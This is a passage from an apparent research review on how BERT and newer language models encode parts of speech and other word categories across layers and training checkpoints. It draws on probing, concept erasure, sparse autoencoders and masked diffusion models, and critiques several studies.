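Nonlinear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and linear edits only in layers 10 to 12, which is a more serious problem for the early-layer results. Linear erasure at layer 3 could leave part of the category behind and make it seem less important than it is, while the unrelated damage makes it seem more important. If the older method's many deletions also destroyed nonlinear traces of the category, some of the loss that disappears with the newer methods might have been a real effect of removing it.

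Another weakness of erasing a category from a single layer is that later layers may restore it. Belrose and colleagues prevented this by applying LEACE at every layer, though only in networks that predict the next word. In LLaMA 7B, removing part-of-speech information raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 that token frequencies alone would give. Losing part-of-speech information can't by itself explain a loss that high, so even this careful method seems to cause considerable unrelated damage when applied throughout a network.

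Semantic tags become more separable with depth, as parts of speech do, but none of these experiments removed them, so we don't know whether BERT's predictions depend on them. Erasing parts of speech doesn't settle this, because a method that makes determiners look like other words on average can leave intact the differences between "every", "no" and "some" that semantic tags depend on. Named entities have been removed only with the older method, because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the original data.

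It is also unclear whether the category of one masked word helps BERT predict another. The amnesic experiments masked one word at a time and measured the prediction at that same word. The study of grammatical number came closest to testing this, since it erased number at the noun and measured the effect at the verb, but the noun was visible.

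## When categories appear during training

Most of the experiments so far examined trained networks. Researchers can also study when the categories form by testing checkpoints, copies of a network saved at intervals during training. In BERT, linear probes identify parts of speech nearly as accurately after 10,000 training steps as after 2 million. By step 10,000, the network has already become better at predicting words, and it keeps improving long afterwards. This timing is consistent with the view that categories help prediction, but also with other explanations.

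### Word frequencies first, then neighbouring words

An untrained network gives all tokens roughly the same probability, which for a vocabulary of 30,000 costs about 14.9 bits per hidden word. The easiest improvement is to ignore the context and give common tokens more probability than rare ones. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained a BERT and three other networks for a million steps each, and compared their predictions with simpler ones at about 200 points along the way. All four networks first approached plain word frequencies. They then approached the predictions that adjacent words give on their own. For BERT, this means the two neighbours of the hidden word:

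P(w | left, right) ∝ P(w | left) × P(right | w)

Later the predictions moved away from these too. BERT's architecture doesn't favour adjacent words, so Chang and Bergen suspect that the stages come from the task. Their later survey, *Language Model Behavior*, reports that masked models learn syntactic rules within roughly the first 20% of training.

The words next to a mask can be enough to identify the missing word's category. In "bought a [MASK] in", for example, "a" and "in" suggest a singular noun. A network could therefore learn a good deal about categories while it still relies mainly on adjacent words.

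*Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (Chiang, Huang and Lee, 2020) tracked the order in which ALBERT, a variant of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer, learns to predict hidden words. ALBERT learned function words, such as determiners and prepositions, before content words. Among content words, it learned verbs early and proper nouns late. BERT also learned function words first.

Word frequency may explain much of the apparent order in which the network learns categories. Chang and Bergen counted a word as learned once its average prediction loss had fallen halfway from the level expected from random guessing to its lowest value. By this definition, frequency alone explained over 90% of the variation in when the networks learned 611 common English words. In BERT, a word's class made no significant difference once they had accounted for frequency, length and a few other factors.

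The definition favours frequent words. In one of the other networks, the surprisal of "for" fell from 14.9 bits to 4.4, so the halfway mark was about 9.7 bits. If a network predicts words from their frequency alone, a word that makes up 1% of all text has a surprisal of only 6.6 bits, so it counts as learned before the network has used any context.

### Measuring information by description length

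In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) examined the network's internal representations rather than its predictions. They used the MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT copies trained from different starting weights, five of which have checkpoints up to 2 million steps. The first public checkpoint after the start is at step 20,000, when many probe scores are already close to their final values, so the researchers retrained the early part. This gave them 290 networks in total. On each one they trained linear probes for nine tasks, including parts of speech, named entities and semantic tags. Judging by the description of the experiment, the words were left unmasked.

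Accuracy is a poor guide to what such early networks have learned. Even at step 0, the part-of-speech probe had an F1 score above 0.6, probably because it memorised which random vector belonged to which word. The researchers therefore also measured codelength, which counts the effort that a probe needs. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can transmit a probe, followed by whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct its predictions. The total cost in bits is

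L = −E[Σ log₂ p(label | vector)] + KL(β ‖ γ)

The first term is the code length of the corrections. The second is the code length of the probe, measured by how far its weights β depart from a starting assumption γ that most weights are close to zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 words fall into four equally common categories. Sending the labels directly takes 2 bits each, or 2,000 bits. With a probe that gives the right category a probability of 0.9 every time, sending the labels takes only 152 bits. If describing the probe takes another 300 bits, the total is 452. A probe that has memorised individual words might be just as accurate but take 1,500 bits to describe, for a total of 1,652. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report each codelength as a percentage of the codelength for the untrained network, so a lower percentage means training has made the labels easier to extract.

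### Parts of speech early, names late

F1 scores rose steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. The score for parts of speech passed 90% of its final value within about 10,000 steps, or 0.5% of the full training. Semantic tags improved in a similar way, with more variation. Grammatical dependencies took about 100,000 steps, and named entities were still improving after that.

Some classes developed later than average. Among parts of speech, nouns kept improving after the others had levelled off. Among named entities, the late classes were mainly people and organisations, and to a lesser extent products and events. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that the network keeps encountering new names and learns to represent them better, whereas closed classes such as determiners are soon complete.

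Other masked models learned in a similar order. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa for a million steps and probed about 62 checkpoints. On average, scores on the linguistic probes made 97% of their total improvement in the first 20% of training, while the model learned facts more slowly. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021), a RoBERTa trained on a much smaller corpus reached its best part-of-speech scores after 30 to 60 passes through the data. Its named-entity scores kept improving, and the best checkpoint overall came at around 450 passes.

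A representation can keep changing after a probe's score stops improving. The codelength for parts of speech continued to fall after F1 had levelled off, so the category became easier to extract even though the probe made few more correct predictions.

### How the category directions and layers shift

Each probe also picks out a set of directions in the vector space, which makes it possible to compare two probes without comparing their predictions. For two single directions, the measure is the ordinary angle between them: 45° for (1, 0) and (1, 1), and 90° if they have nothing in common. For sets of directions, the researchers computed

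angles = arccos(singular values of Q_Aᵀ Q_B)

where the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two sets.

During the steep phase, a task's directions turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training they turned by only 5° to 20°, even though the later checkpoints are on average about 70,000 steps apart and the early ones 1,000 or fewer. A direction that separates nouns at step 5,000 may therefore be of little use later. The angle between a task's directions in networks with different starting weights was always above 80°. Such large angles are unsurprising even if the networks encode the same categories equally well, because nothing forces the same position in the vector to mean the same thing in both.

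Parts of speech and grammatical dependencies had similar directions throughout training. Named entities overlapped with parts of speech and semantic tags. Related tasks overlapped most from about 10,000 to 100,000 steps and less afterward, as if the network first used shared features and later developed more specific ones.

The layers that hold the information moved as well. Like Tenney and colleagues, the researchers let each probe learn its own weighting of the layers, and they summarised the weights by their centre of gravity, the weighted average of the layer numbers. Between 100 and 1,000 steps, the centre for every task was in the lower half of the network. It then climbed until about 10,000 steps. The tasks separated only gradually, up to about 500,000 steps, with parts of speech and other syntactic labels settling in the middle layers. The ordering of tasks by layer that Tenney and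 colleagues found in a finished BERT is thus a late development. (The centre is only a summary. The weights for parts of speech were spread over many layers even at the end.)

Chiang and colleagues saw a related pattern in ALBERT. At first, parts of speech were harder to predict from layers near the output than from layers near the input. The layers near the output then overtook the others, and later declined somewhat. The middle-layer peak in trained networks may therefore arise partly because layers near the output lose category information they once had.

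### Attention heads that link related words

Some of BERT's attention heads, which mix information between words in parallel within each layer, specialise in grammatical links. In "Sarah bought a book", one head might connect the object "book" with its verb "bought", and another might connect "a" with "book". In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) investigated when such heads appear and whether the network depends on them. They trained the smaller BERT from three sets of starting weights and analysed the first 300,000 steps.

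They measured the links by choosing the best head for each type of grammatical relation and counting how often a word's strongest attention link in that head, in either direction, was to the word it grammatically depends on. This score jumped abruptly in all three networks, and the prediction loss fell steeply at about the same time, around 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

A second jump, in scores on the BLiMP test, came after the attention score had levelled off. BLiMP is made up of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The network is correct if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher score. The researchers calculated these scores by masking one word at a time.

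To test whether the heads matter, the researchers changed what the network was trained to minimise:

loss = prediction loss + λ × total attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ suppresses the links and a negative λ promotes them. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three networks were as follows, where GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which they fine-tuned each network:

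| Attention to grammatical links | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the network typically assigned the hidden word a probability of about 17% with normal training, 13% with suppression and 9% with promotion. The links therefore help, but forcing the network to attend to them lowers the probability more than suppressing them does.

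Chen and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they conclude that this attention structure is necessary for grammatical ability. Guessing would be right half the time on BLiMP, so the suppressed networks kept about 70% of the normal networks' advantage over chance. The researchers also note that the network eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities. Across 25 normally trained MultiBERTs, the attention score was unrelated to either prediction loss or BLiMP accuracy.

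Early in training, the suppressed networks improved sooner than normally trained ones, with a sudden drop in loss at around 6,000 steps. They seemed to rely more on distant words and less on nearby ones. This may be why suppressing the links for only 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss than normal training, though the benefit was no longer significant after longer training. When suppression continued well past the early drop, the attention structure no longer appeared abruptly, even after the researchers lifted the penalty.

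### What these links say about categories

Grammatical links between words are distinct from word categories, so the network could represent either without the other. An attention head could link many determiners to their nouns by attending to the next word, and a network could represent "book" as a noun without linking it to "bought".

Still, the two are probably related. In "a very old book", a head that links "a" to its noun has to skip two words, and it would help if the vector at "book" already indicated a noun. Categories at visible words could then contribute to predictions at other positions by helping heads attend to the right words. Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because they did not measure how well parts of speech could be read from the suppressed networks.

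The two sets of experiments also don't establish whether parts of speech or the attention structure came first. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues could read parts of speech well by 10,000 steps, before the jump in attention that Chen and colleagues saw in their own networks. But the MultiBERTs learned somewhat faster than those networks, and their attention structure was already in place by 20,000 steps. The public checkpoints are too far apart to show how much earlier it appeared.

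### Further training of a large model

Category information can still change slightly after a model's main training. In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) further trained Llama-3-8B, which predicts the next word, on scientific abstracts, news and YouTube comments. Some versions also received extra sentences with nouns, verbs or adjectives replaced by related words, such as "coach" by "trainer". Control versions received the original sentences repeated the same number of times.

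Linear probes then had to tell nouns, verbs and adjectives apart. Compared with the original model, these were the changes in accuracy for the controls, in percentage points:

| Layer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | −0.08 | −0.10 | +0.25 | +1.23 | +0.33 | +0.76 | +1.01 | +1.27 | +1.52 |

The gains were mainly in the later layers, apart from an increase at layer 12. The versions with replaced words gained about as much at the last layer, 1.46 or 1.76 points depending on where the replacements came from. Ordinary further training therefore accounts for most of the effect.

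The effect of replacing words on word prediction depended on the training text. Compared with the controls, it improved perplexity by 5.5% on average for models trained on news and worsened it by 8.2% for those trained on abstracts. How well probes could read the categories hardly differed on average between the two kinds of training, but the probe results average over all the training texts, so they can't show whether readability changed in the same direction within each one. The study provides little evidence about how categories first form, since Llama had them before the experiment began and wasn't trained to fill in masked words.

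### Whether categories come before good predictions

Word prediction begins to improve before the categories appear. In the early training runs by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, the masked-word loss began to fall after about 100 steps, and the probe scores began to rise after roughly ten times as many. This would be expected if the network first learns word frequencies, which requires no information about the category of the word missing from a particular gap.

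Part-of-speech probing and word prediction improve together for a while, but probe accuracy levels off first. In ALBERT, it stopped improving after about 100,000 of a million training steps. With artificial text from a known grammar, it also levelled off well before training ended. The categories are therefore available early enough to help with much of the later improvement in prediction. This counts against the idea that they appear only once the network can already predict words well.

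But the same order would occur if categories were a by-product, since partial evidence about a word can be enough to reveal its category. Probe accuracy on parts of speech also has less room to improve, because a probe can label most visible words correctly from their identity alone. These studies mostly probe visible words, so they don't show when the network begins to infer the category of a hidden word.

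A more direct measurement would split the loss at masked positions into a part for predicting the category and a part for predicting the word, at each checkpoint. This would show which part falls first, but the category part could fall first just because categories are easier to predict. Testing whether later learning depends on the categories requires intervening during training, as Chen and colleagues did for attention.

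Nikoulina and colleagues trained BERT to predict words while penalising it for vectors from which a second network could predict the part of speech. They also removed categories from trained networks, and merged the rarest tags step by step into coarser labellings. The more information a labelling carried about the text, the more its removal harmed word prediction.

However, the penalty did not always remove the category completely, and the artificial labellings were all coarser versions of real parts of speech. An arbitrary grouping of words with the same amount of information would have been a better comparison. If removing real categories slowed learning more than removing such a grouping, that would be evidence that the network uses the real categories to make its predictions.

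## Parts of speech in the layers of recent models

Most of what researchers know about grammar inside Transformers comes from studying BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies that appeared up to July 2025. BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Only 13% of the studies compared bidirectional models with left-to-right ones.

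Newer studies find that parts of speech are still easy to read in recent networks, but how their vectors change with depth varies between networks. These studies mostly examine visible words, and most of their networks were trained to predict the next word. They can therefore check what earlier studies found for visible words in BERT, but they don't test whether categories also become more separable at masked positions in newer masked models.

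### Old and new networks side by side

In the comparison by Li and Subramani, old and new networks shared a broad pattern: inflection stayed readable throughout, while a word's base form generally became harder to read with depth. How far it faded varied, as some of their accuracies for English show, in percent, at the first, middle and last layers:

| Network | Training task | Base form | Inflection |
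|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (smaller version) | Masked words | 86, 67, 51 | 93, 98, 95 |
| DeBERTa-v3 (large) | Spotting replaced words | 91, 67, 31 | 94, 97, 96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Next word | 94, 69, 73 | 94, 96, 95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Next word | 86, 80, 75 | 91, 97, 96 |

Masking can't be the whole reason why word identity fades most in the two encoders, because DeBERTa-v3 shows the steepest fall and didn't learn by filling in hidden words. (The English data contained only nouns, verbs and adjectives, so it says nothing about closed classes.)

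The high accuracy on inflection in the first layers partly reflects the probe's ability to memorize labels for word forms. Li and Subramani also gave each word form a random label, as Hewitt and Liang had done, and measured selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. In Llama's first layer, selectivity for inflection was only 4 points, so the probe learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones. A quarter of the way through the layers, it was 52 points. In BERT, selectivity rose from 35 points in the first layer to 61 in the last, mainly because the random labels became harder to learn.

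The same caution applies to their results on training. In Pythia-6.9B, which is trained to predict the next word, probes read inflection accurately after a single training step, at the earliest checkpoint. As with an untrained BERT, the probes were probably just detecting word forms. Selectivity rose over the first few checkpoints and then levelled off. Accuracy on base forms tended to fall during training, so the network's vectors became less tied to particular words.

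Old and new networks also represent grammatical links similarly. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, studied five networks, including BERT, GPT-2 and ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT. For each layer, they trained a linear map to make the squared distance between two words match the number of grammatical links between them. Some kinds of link were far easier to recover than others, and much the same factors made a link easy to recover in all five networks. The easiest included links that involve a small, closed set of words, such as the link between "was" and "eaten" in "the cake was eaten".

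Most of the differences between kinds of link were explained by the usual distance between the linked words and by how varied the vectors were for the head, the word that the other one depends on. More variety made a link harder to recover. None of this held in a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words.

### Intrinsic dimension and information imbalance

Probes test whether a category can be read from a model's vectors. Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, instead studied how the surroundings of a word's vector change with depth, and whether this depends on the word's part of speech. They compared two encoders trained to fill in hidden words, ModernBERT and BigBird-RoBERTa (a variant of RoBERTa for long texts), with two decoders trained to predict the next word, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500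 words and labelled the parts of speech with an automatic tagger.

Their first measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which vectors vary locally. Points on a curled sheet of paper have an intrinsic dimension of 2, although the paper sits in a three-dimensional room. To estimate it, draw two balls around a vector, the smaller with τ times the radius of the larger, and count the other vectors in each. In d dimensions the smaller ball has τ^d times the volume, so if the vectors are evenly spread,

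d = log(k_small / k_large) / log τ

Suppose the smaller ball has half the radius. If the count drops from 40 to 10, the dimension is 2, and if it drops from 40 to 5, the dimension is 3. For determiners, the researchers average both counts over all the determiners in a document before taking the ratio.

However, the neighbours they count can be any part of speech, so the result describes the region around determiners, which may contain many other words. The dimension in manifold capacity describes the cloud of determiners itself, as other clouds constrain it. The two numbers can therefore move in opposite directions without contradiction.

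The second measure, information imbalance, tracks whether a word keeps the same neighbours. For each word, find the nearest neighbour in layer A and look up how near that neighbour is in layer B, where rank 1 means the nearest:

Δ_p(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A

The average is over all words with part of speech p, and N is the number of tokens in the document. With 1,200 tokens, random ranks would average about 600, which gives an imbalance of 1. If the neighbours that determiners have in layer 10 ranked 60th on average in layer 1, the imbalance would be 0.1, so determiners would still be near mostly the same words as in layer 1. The neighbours can again be any part of speech, so a determiner that moves away from other determiners and towards its noun, for example, would raise the imbalance.

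### When each class expands and contracts

Vallisa and colleagues conclude that closed-class words expand into more dimensions earlier than open-class words, and contract sooner. The details for each network are less tidy:

| Network | How the dimension changes |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Closed classes reach a plateau in the middle layers, before the open classes peak. Determiners contract sharply at layer 16. |
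| BigBird-RoBERTa | Determiners, pronouns and proper nouns contract over the first half, then join a shared peak at layer 13. |
| Gemma-2-2B | Closed classes, verbs and adverbs peak at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13. Nouns and adjectives peak later. |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Prepositions peak at layer 4, and determiners, pronouns and adverbs at layer 9. All classes peak at layer 15, and determiners and pronouns again at layer 19. |

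"Closed classes first" is only a rough summary of how the four models behave, and it fits ModernBERT best. In BigBird, determiners and pronouns contract at first. In Gemma, two of the open classes keep pace with the closed ones, and in Llama, determiners and pronouns peak last. The classes still take different paths, as open and closed classes did in the original BERT, but in all four models their dimensions become more similar in the last layers.

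### Neighbours in encoders and decoders

The encoders and decoders differed more clearly in how closed-class words changed neighbours. In the encoders, these words mostly kept their first-layer neighbours, although determiners in ModernBERT changed abruptly. In the decoders, they moved furthest from their original neighbours in the middle layers.

Vallisa and colleagues attribute this to the direction of attention. In "a book", an encoder's vector at "a" can draw on "book" from the first layer. They argue that a decoder can establish the relation only after it has processed "book". But a decoder's vector at "a" can't draw on "book" in any layer, so this doesn't explain why that vector's neighbours change.

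The training task is a more likely reason. A decoder has to predict the next word from the vector at "a", so that vector should move away from the vectors at other occurrences of "a" and towards those at positions where similar words follow. This would fit the shift from the current word to the next that Voita and colleagues saw when they trained one architecture on different tasks.

The researchers also report that changes in dimension and changes in neighbourhood occur together. They compared each layer's neighbours with those in the last layer for the encoders, and with those in the first layer for the decoders. One reason was that, in the encoders, the comparison with the first layer hardly varied with depth. However, part of the reported difference between encoders and decoders comes from this choice of reference layer.

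### Does compression make a category easier to read?

Vallisa and colleagues report that grammatical role is most linearly readable in the layers where the vectors are most compressed, but their experiment didn't test grammatical role. Its classifier had to predict the medical specialty, such as cardiology or neurology, of each of 928 medical abstracts.

For each layer of the two encoders, the researchers averaged the vectors of all the words in an abstract that belonged to one part of speech, and trained a classifier to predict the abstract's specialty from the averages. The classifier was more accurate in layers with a lower intrinsic dimension, most clearly for determiners, pronouns and prepositions. The researchers also pooled the closed-class words, such as "the" and "of", and compared them with the open-class words. In the early layers, the closed-class words predicted the specialty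 much less accurately, but around layer 19 their accuracy rose steeply and nearly matched that of the open-class words.

The experiment shows that function words take on the topic of the text around them. This could help explain why closed classes lose separability in BERT, since two determiners differ more when one carries information about cardiology and the other about neurology. The link with compression is weaker evidence, because any two quantities that change steadily with depth will be correlated across layers.

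Li and Subramani's results also suggest that compression can change without a matching change in readability. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, one or two directions accounted for most of the variance because a few numbers in each vector had become extremely large (up to about 8,000 in the smaller Qwen2.5, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B). Yet probes identified inflection about as well there as in neighbouring layers. The compression measure covers all the vectors at once rather than the surroundings of each word, so it doesn't directly test the claim.

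### Classifying words by geometry alone

Vallisa and colleagues did test directly whether geometry reveals the part of speech. They took 10,000 random words and described each one only by its local dimension and its neighbour ranks at every layer. A linear classifier then had to tell seven parts of speech apart, or just function words (determiners, pronouns and prepositions) from content words. As a control, they shuffled each word's features. These are the accuracies in percent:

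| Features from | Seven classes | Shuffled | Function or content | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 39.4 | 18.3 | 81.4 | 66.7 |
| BigBird-RoBERTa | 35.8 | 18.9 | 81.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2 | 18.2 | 79.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.1 | 15.8 | 80.4 | 60.8 |
| All four | 52.9 | 17.1 | 87.8 | 59.3 |

The masked networks did about as well as the next-word networks, so the training task seems to matter little here. Combining the features of all four networks improved the results a good deal, but no single network has all of those features, so the rows for individual networks better show what one network's geometry contains.

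The shuffled features are also a weak baseline. The reported precision and recall imply that about 37% of the words were function words, so always answering "content" would be right 63% of the time. For the seven classes, *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough baseline. It uses an English corpus of mixed genres in which nouns make up about 26% of the words from these classes. If the proportions were similar here, always answering "noun" would beat the shuffled features by 7 to 10 percentage points. ModernBERT's 39% is still clearly better than this noun baseline, but far below the roughly 90% achieved by giving each word its most frequent tag.

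Vallisa and colleagues conclude that the geometry encodes grammatical role "independently of lexical identity". The classifier never receives the word, but its features can still depend on the word. In a document of 1,200 words, "the" might occur 60 times. In the early layers these 60 vectors are nearly the same, so the nearest neighbour of one "the" is usually another. The nearest neighbour of a noun that occurs only once must be a different word. The features could therefore reveal how often a word is repeated, and function words are repeated most.

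One check would be to compare determiners with nouns that occur equally often in the same document. Another would be to test the classifier only on words absent from its training data. Random sampling doesn't ensure this, since "the" will appear in both the training and test data. The second check is limited for determiners, because the class has so few words that leaving out "the" and "a" removes most of the examples.

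### Parts of speech in a sparse autoencoder

Bondielli and colleagues ran into the same problem with a different method. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

All vectors share the same directions d and offset b, but each has its own strengths z, and training keeps nearly all of these at zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers hope that a latent will be active only when some recognisable feature is present, such as the past tense.

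Bondielli and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, a model that predicts the next word, using an autoencoder that turns each of the model's vectors of 4,096 numbers into 131,072 latents. They worked mainly with layer 30 of 32. For each of 17 parts of speech, they trained a linear probe on the latents and ranked the latents by how strongly they counted in favour of that class. They then counted how many of the top latents they needed for 95% of the words in the class to activate at least one of them.

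No part of speech corresponded to just one latent. Coordinating conjunctions needed about 4, determiners 11, prepositions 16, nouns 34, verbs 52 and adjectives 81. The groups for all 17 classes contained 498 latents in total, and a classifier that used only these was about as accurate as one that used every latent (87% against 88%). Replacing the 498 with random latents reduced accuracy to 24%.

However, the groups also respond to words outside their class. On short test sentences such as "I see the dog", a group was active on 94% of the words it should cover, but only 19% of all activations were on words of the right class. So a latent in the noun group may also respond to adjectives or to the first word of a sentence.

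The total hardly changed with depth, going from 530 latents at layer 2 to 501 at layer 15 and 498 at layer 30, but prepositions fell from 71 latents to 16 and nouns rose from 12 to 34. The accuracy of the compact classifier stayed at 87–88%, so the network seems to rearrange the information about parts of speech without making it much easier to read.

To test whether the probes merely recognised words, the researchers gave each word a random part of speech. Accuracy fell from 88% to 54%, and they conclude that word identity "plays a minor role". In their other baseline, however, a probe on Llama's starting vectors, which contain no context, also reached 88%, compared with 92% for a probe on the full vectors at layer 30. A probe can therefore get most of this accuracy from the word alone. The drop with random labels doesn't rule this out, because real tags, unlike random ones, fit the way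 starting vectors are already grouped.

They are more cautious about the size of the groups. A model can represent a class with only a few word forms using one latent for each form and no latent for the whole class. In their test sentences, the latents for determiners behaved almost identically when the determiner was always "the", and varied only when other forms appeared. They therefore think the small groups for closed classes mainly reflect how few words these classes contain.

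### Magnets and an intervention on BERT

None of these results shows whether a network uses the part of speech. Only 19% of the studies reviewed by Graichen and colleagues intervened on a network to test such questions. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) ran such a test on BERT after finding a new pattern in the lengths of vectors.

Whether "the" is a repelling or an attracting magnet in a given layer depends on how the lengths of the other vectors in the text vary with their angle to the vector for "the". It is repelling if the vectors that point in a similar direction tend to be short, and attracting if they tend to be long. The magnet's strength is the R² of a straight-line fit, which is the share of the variation in length that the cosine of the angle explains.

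Liu and colleagues measured this in 100 paragraphs with BERT and four next-word networks: GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. In the early layers, function words were usually the repelling magnets. The correlation between a word's magnet strength and whether it was a function or a content word reached 0.8, and declined in deeper layers. (They gave each paragraph to the next-word networks twice and measured the second copy, so that every word had already had access to the whole paragraph.)

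The magnet measure is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a magnet acts on other vectors, as the name suggests. Suppose that "the", "of" and "and" have short vectors that point in similar directions, while content words have longer vectors that point elsewhere. The vectors most similar to "the" would then be short, so "the" would count as a repelling magnet even if it had no effect on them. The pattern could simply mean that function words have short, similar vectors in the early layers.

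For the intervention, they trained one copy of BERT to tag parts of speech and another to judge whether a text is positive or negative. They then replaced the vectors of strong magnets with zeros, repelling ones in the early layers and attracting ones in the late layers, and compared this with replacing the same number of random vectors. The table shows the accuracy that remained, in percent:

| Layer | Tagging, magnets removed | Tagging, random | Sentiment, magnets removed | Sentiment, random |
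|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 77.9 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 78.5 | 80.8 | 83.8 |
| 3 | 42.7 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 91.7 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 76.3 | 91.0 |
| 12 | 90.2 | 92.9 | 69.6 | 90.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that early magnets matter for syntax and late ones for meaning. The 6.8% accuracy in the early result means the network mislabelled nearly all the words, including those whose vectors were intact. But setting a vector to zero at layer 1 removes the whole word, and function words carry a lot of information about the words around them. The magnets may also have included tags or punctuation marks that BERT relies on for other reasons. A better control would remove function words that aren't magnets, to separate the effect of the geometry from that of losing the word.

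The tagging result for the late layers may not be meaningful. All four figures for layers 10 and 11 are identical to four digits, and they seem to equal the accuracy of the untouched network. The text gives that accuracy as 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, but these look swapped. The simplest explanation is that the tagging network had no strong attracting magnets in those layers, so there was nothing to remove. Both networks had also received extra training for their tasks, so the experiment doesn't test whether BERT needs these vectors to predict a hidden word.

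## Categories and words during generation in masked diffusion models

Most large language models predict the next word, but masked diffusion models write text by predicting masked words over many steps. Researchers can therefore track a masked word's category across generation steps as well as layers. In one model, LLaDA-8B, linear probes identified the part of speech about four times as often as the exact word, but neither score changed much over 32 steps. The difference between the scores doesn't show that the model determines the category before the word.

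### From filling gaps to writing text

*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes masked diffusion as BERT's training procedure with a random masking rate. For LLaDA, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a Transformer with 8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each text, the training program draws a number t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with [MASK] with probability t. The loss for that text is

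loss = −(1/t) × Σ log p(hidden word | visible words), summed over the masked positions

In a sentence of 20 tokens, t = 0.1 masks about two tokens and t = 0.9 about eighteen. Dividing the loss by t keeps heavily masked texts from dominating the total just because they have more masked tokens. Averaged over all values of t, the loss is never lower than the negative log probability the model gives the whole text. Reducing it therefore trains the model to generate texts, which BERT's fixed masking rate of 15% does not guarantee.

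To write an answer, LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by a row of masks. At each step it predicts all the masked words at once, keeps its most confident predictions, and masks the rest again. Given "Sarah bought [MASK] [MASK]", it might fill in "book" at one step and "a" at the next. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the method from 8 billion parameters to 100 billion.

At every step, the model runs the text through all its layers again. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that standard generation uses the last layer's vectors to update the words, then computes new vectors from the updated text. Each vector at a masked position therefore belongs to both a layer and a step. Vectors from higher layers result from more computation on the same visible words, while later steps repeat the computation with more visible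 words, some of which are the model's own guesses and may be wrong.

A masked diffusion model carries only the words over from one step to the next. If its layers compute that a masked position needs a noun but the model leaves that position masked, it has to compute this again in the next step. So if the model first determines the category and then uses it to predict the word, both have to happen across the layers of a single step.

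### Nearly flat curves over 32 steps

In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) tested LLaDA-8B on passages of 10 to 25 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Lu masked 40% of the tokens, let the model fill them in over 32 steps, and recorded the final layer's vector at each originally masked position at every step. Each of three runs used 1,000 passages to train probes and 200 to test them.

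An automatic tagger supplied the parts of speech, which Lu merged into broad groups. The semantic classes were also much coarser than the semantic tags in the BERT experiments. There were only six: entity, number, content word, function word, punctuation and other. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Label | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9 | 60.2 |
| Semantic class | 59.8 | 62.3 |
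| Exact word | 13.4 | 15.5 |

All three scores rose by 2 to 2.5 points. For parts of speech, that is less than the standard deviation between runs, which was 3 to 4 points. These scores came from one probe per label, shared by all the steps. When Lu trained a separate probe for each step, the exact-word score was highest at the first step, so the rise in that score depends on how the probes are trained.

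The order of the scores was more stable. Categories still scored well above words on a second dataset, with 16 steps instead of 32, and with separate probes. But these results all come from one model and one layer.

### Why the categories score higher

The exact-word probe has a much harder task. It must choose among 3,428 words on average, and a third of the test words never appeared as answers in its training data, which limited its accuracy to about 67%. On the remaining words, it was right 23.4% of the time, and the right word was among its top ten guesses 51.7% of the time.

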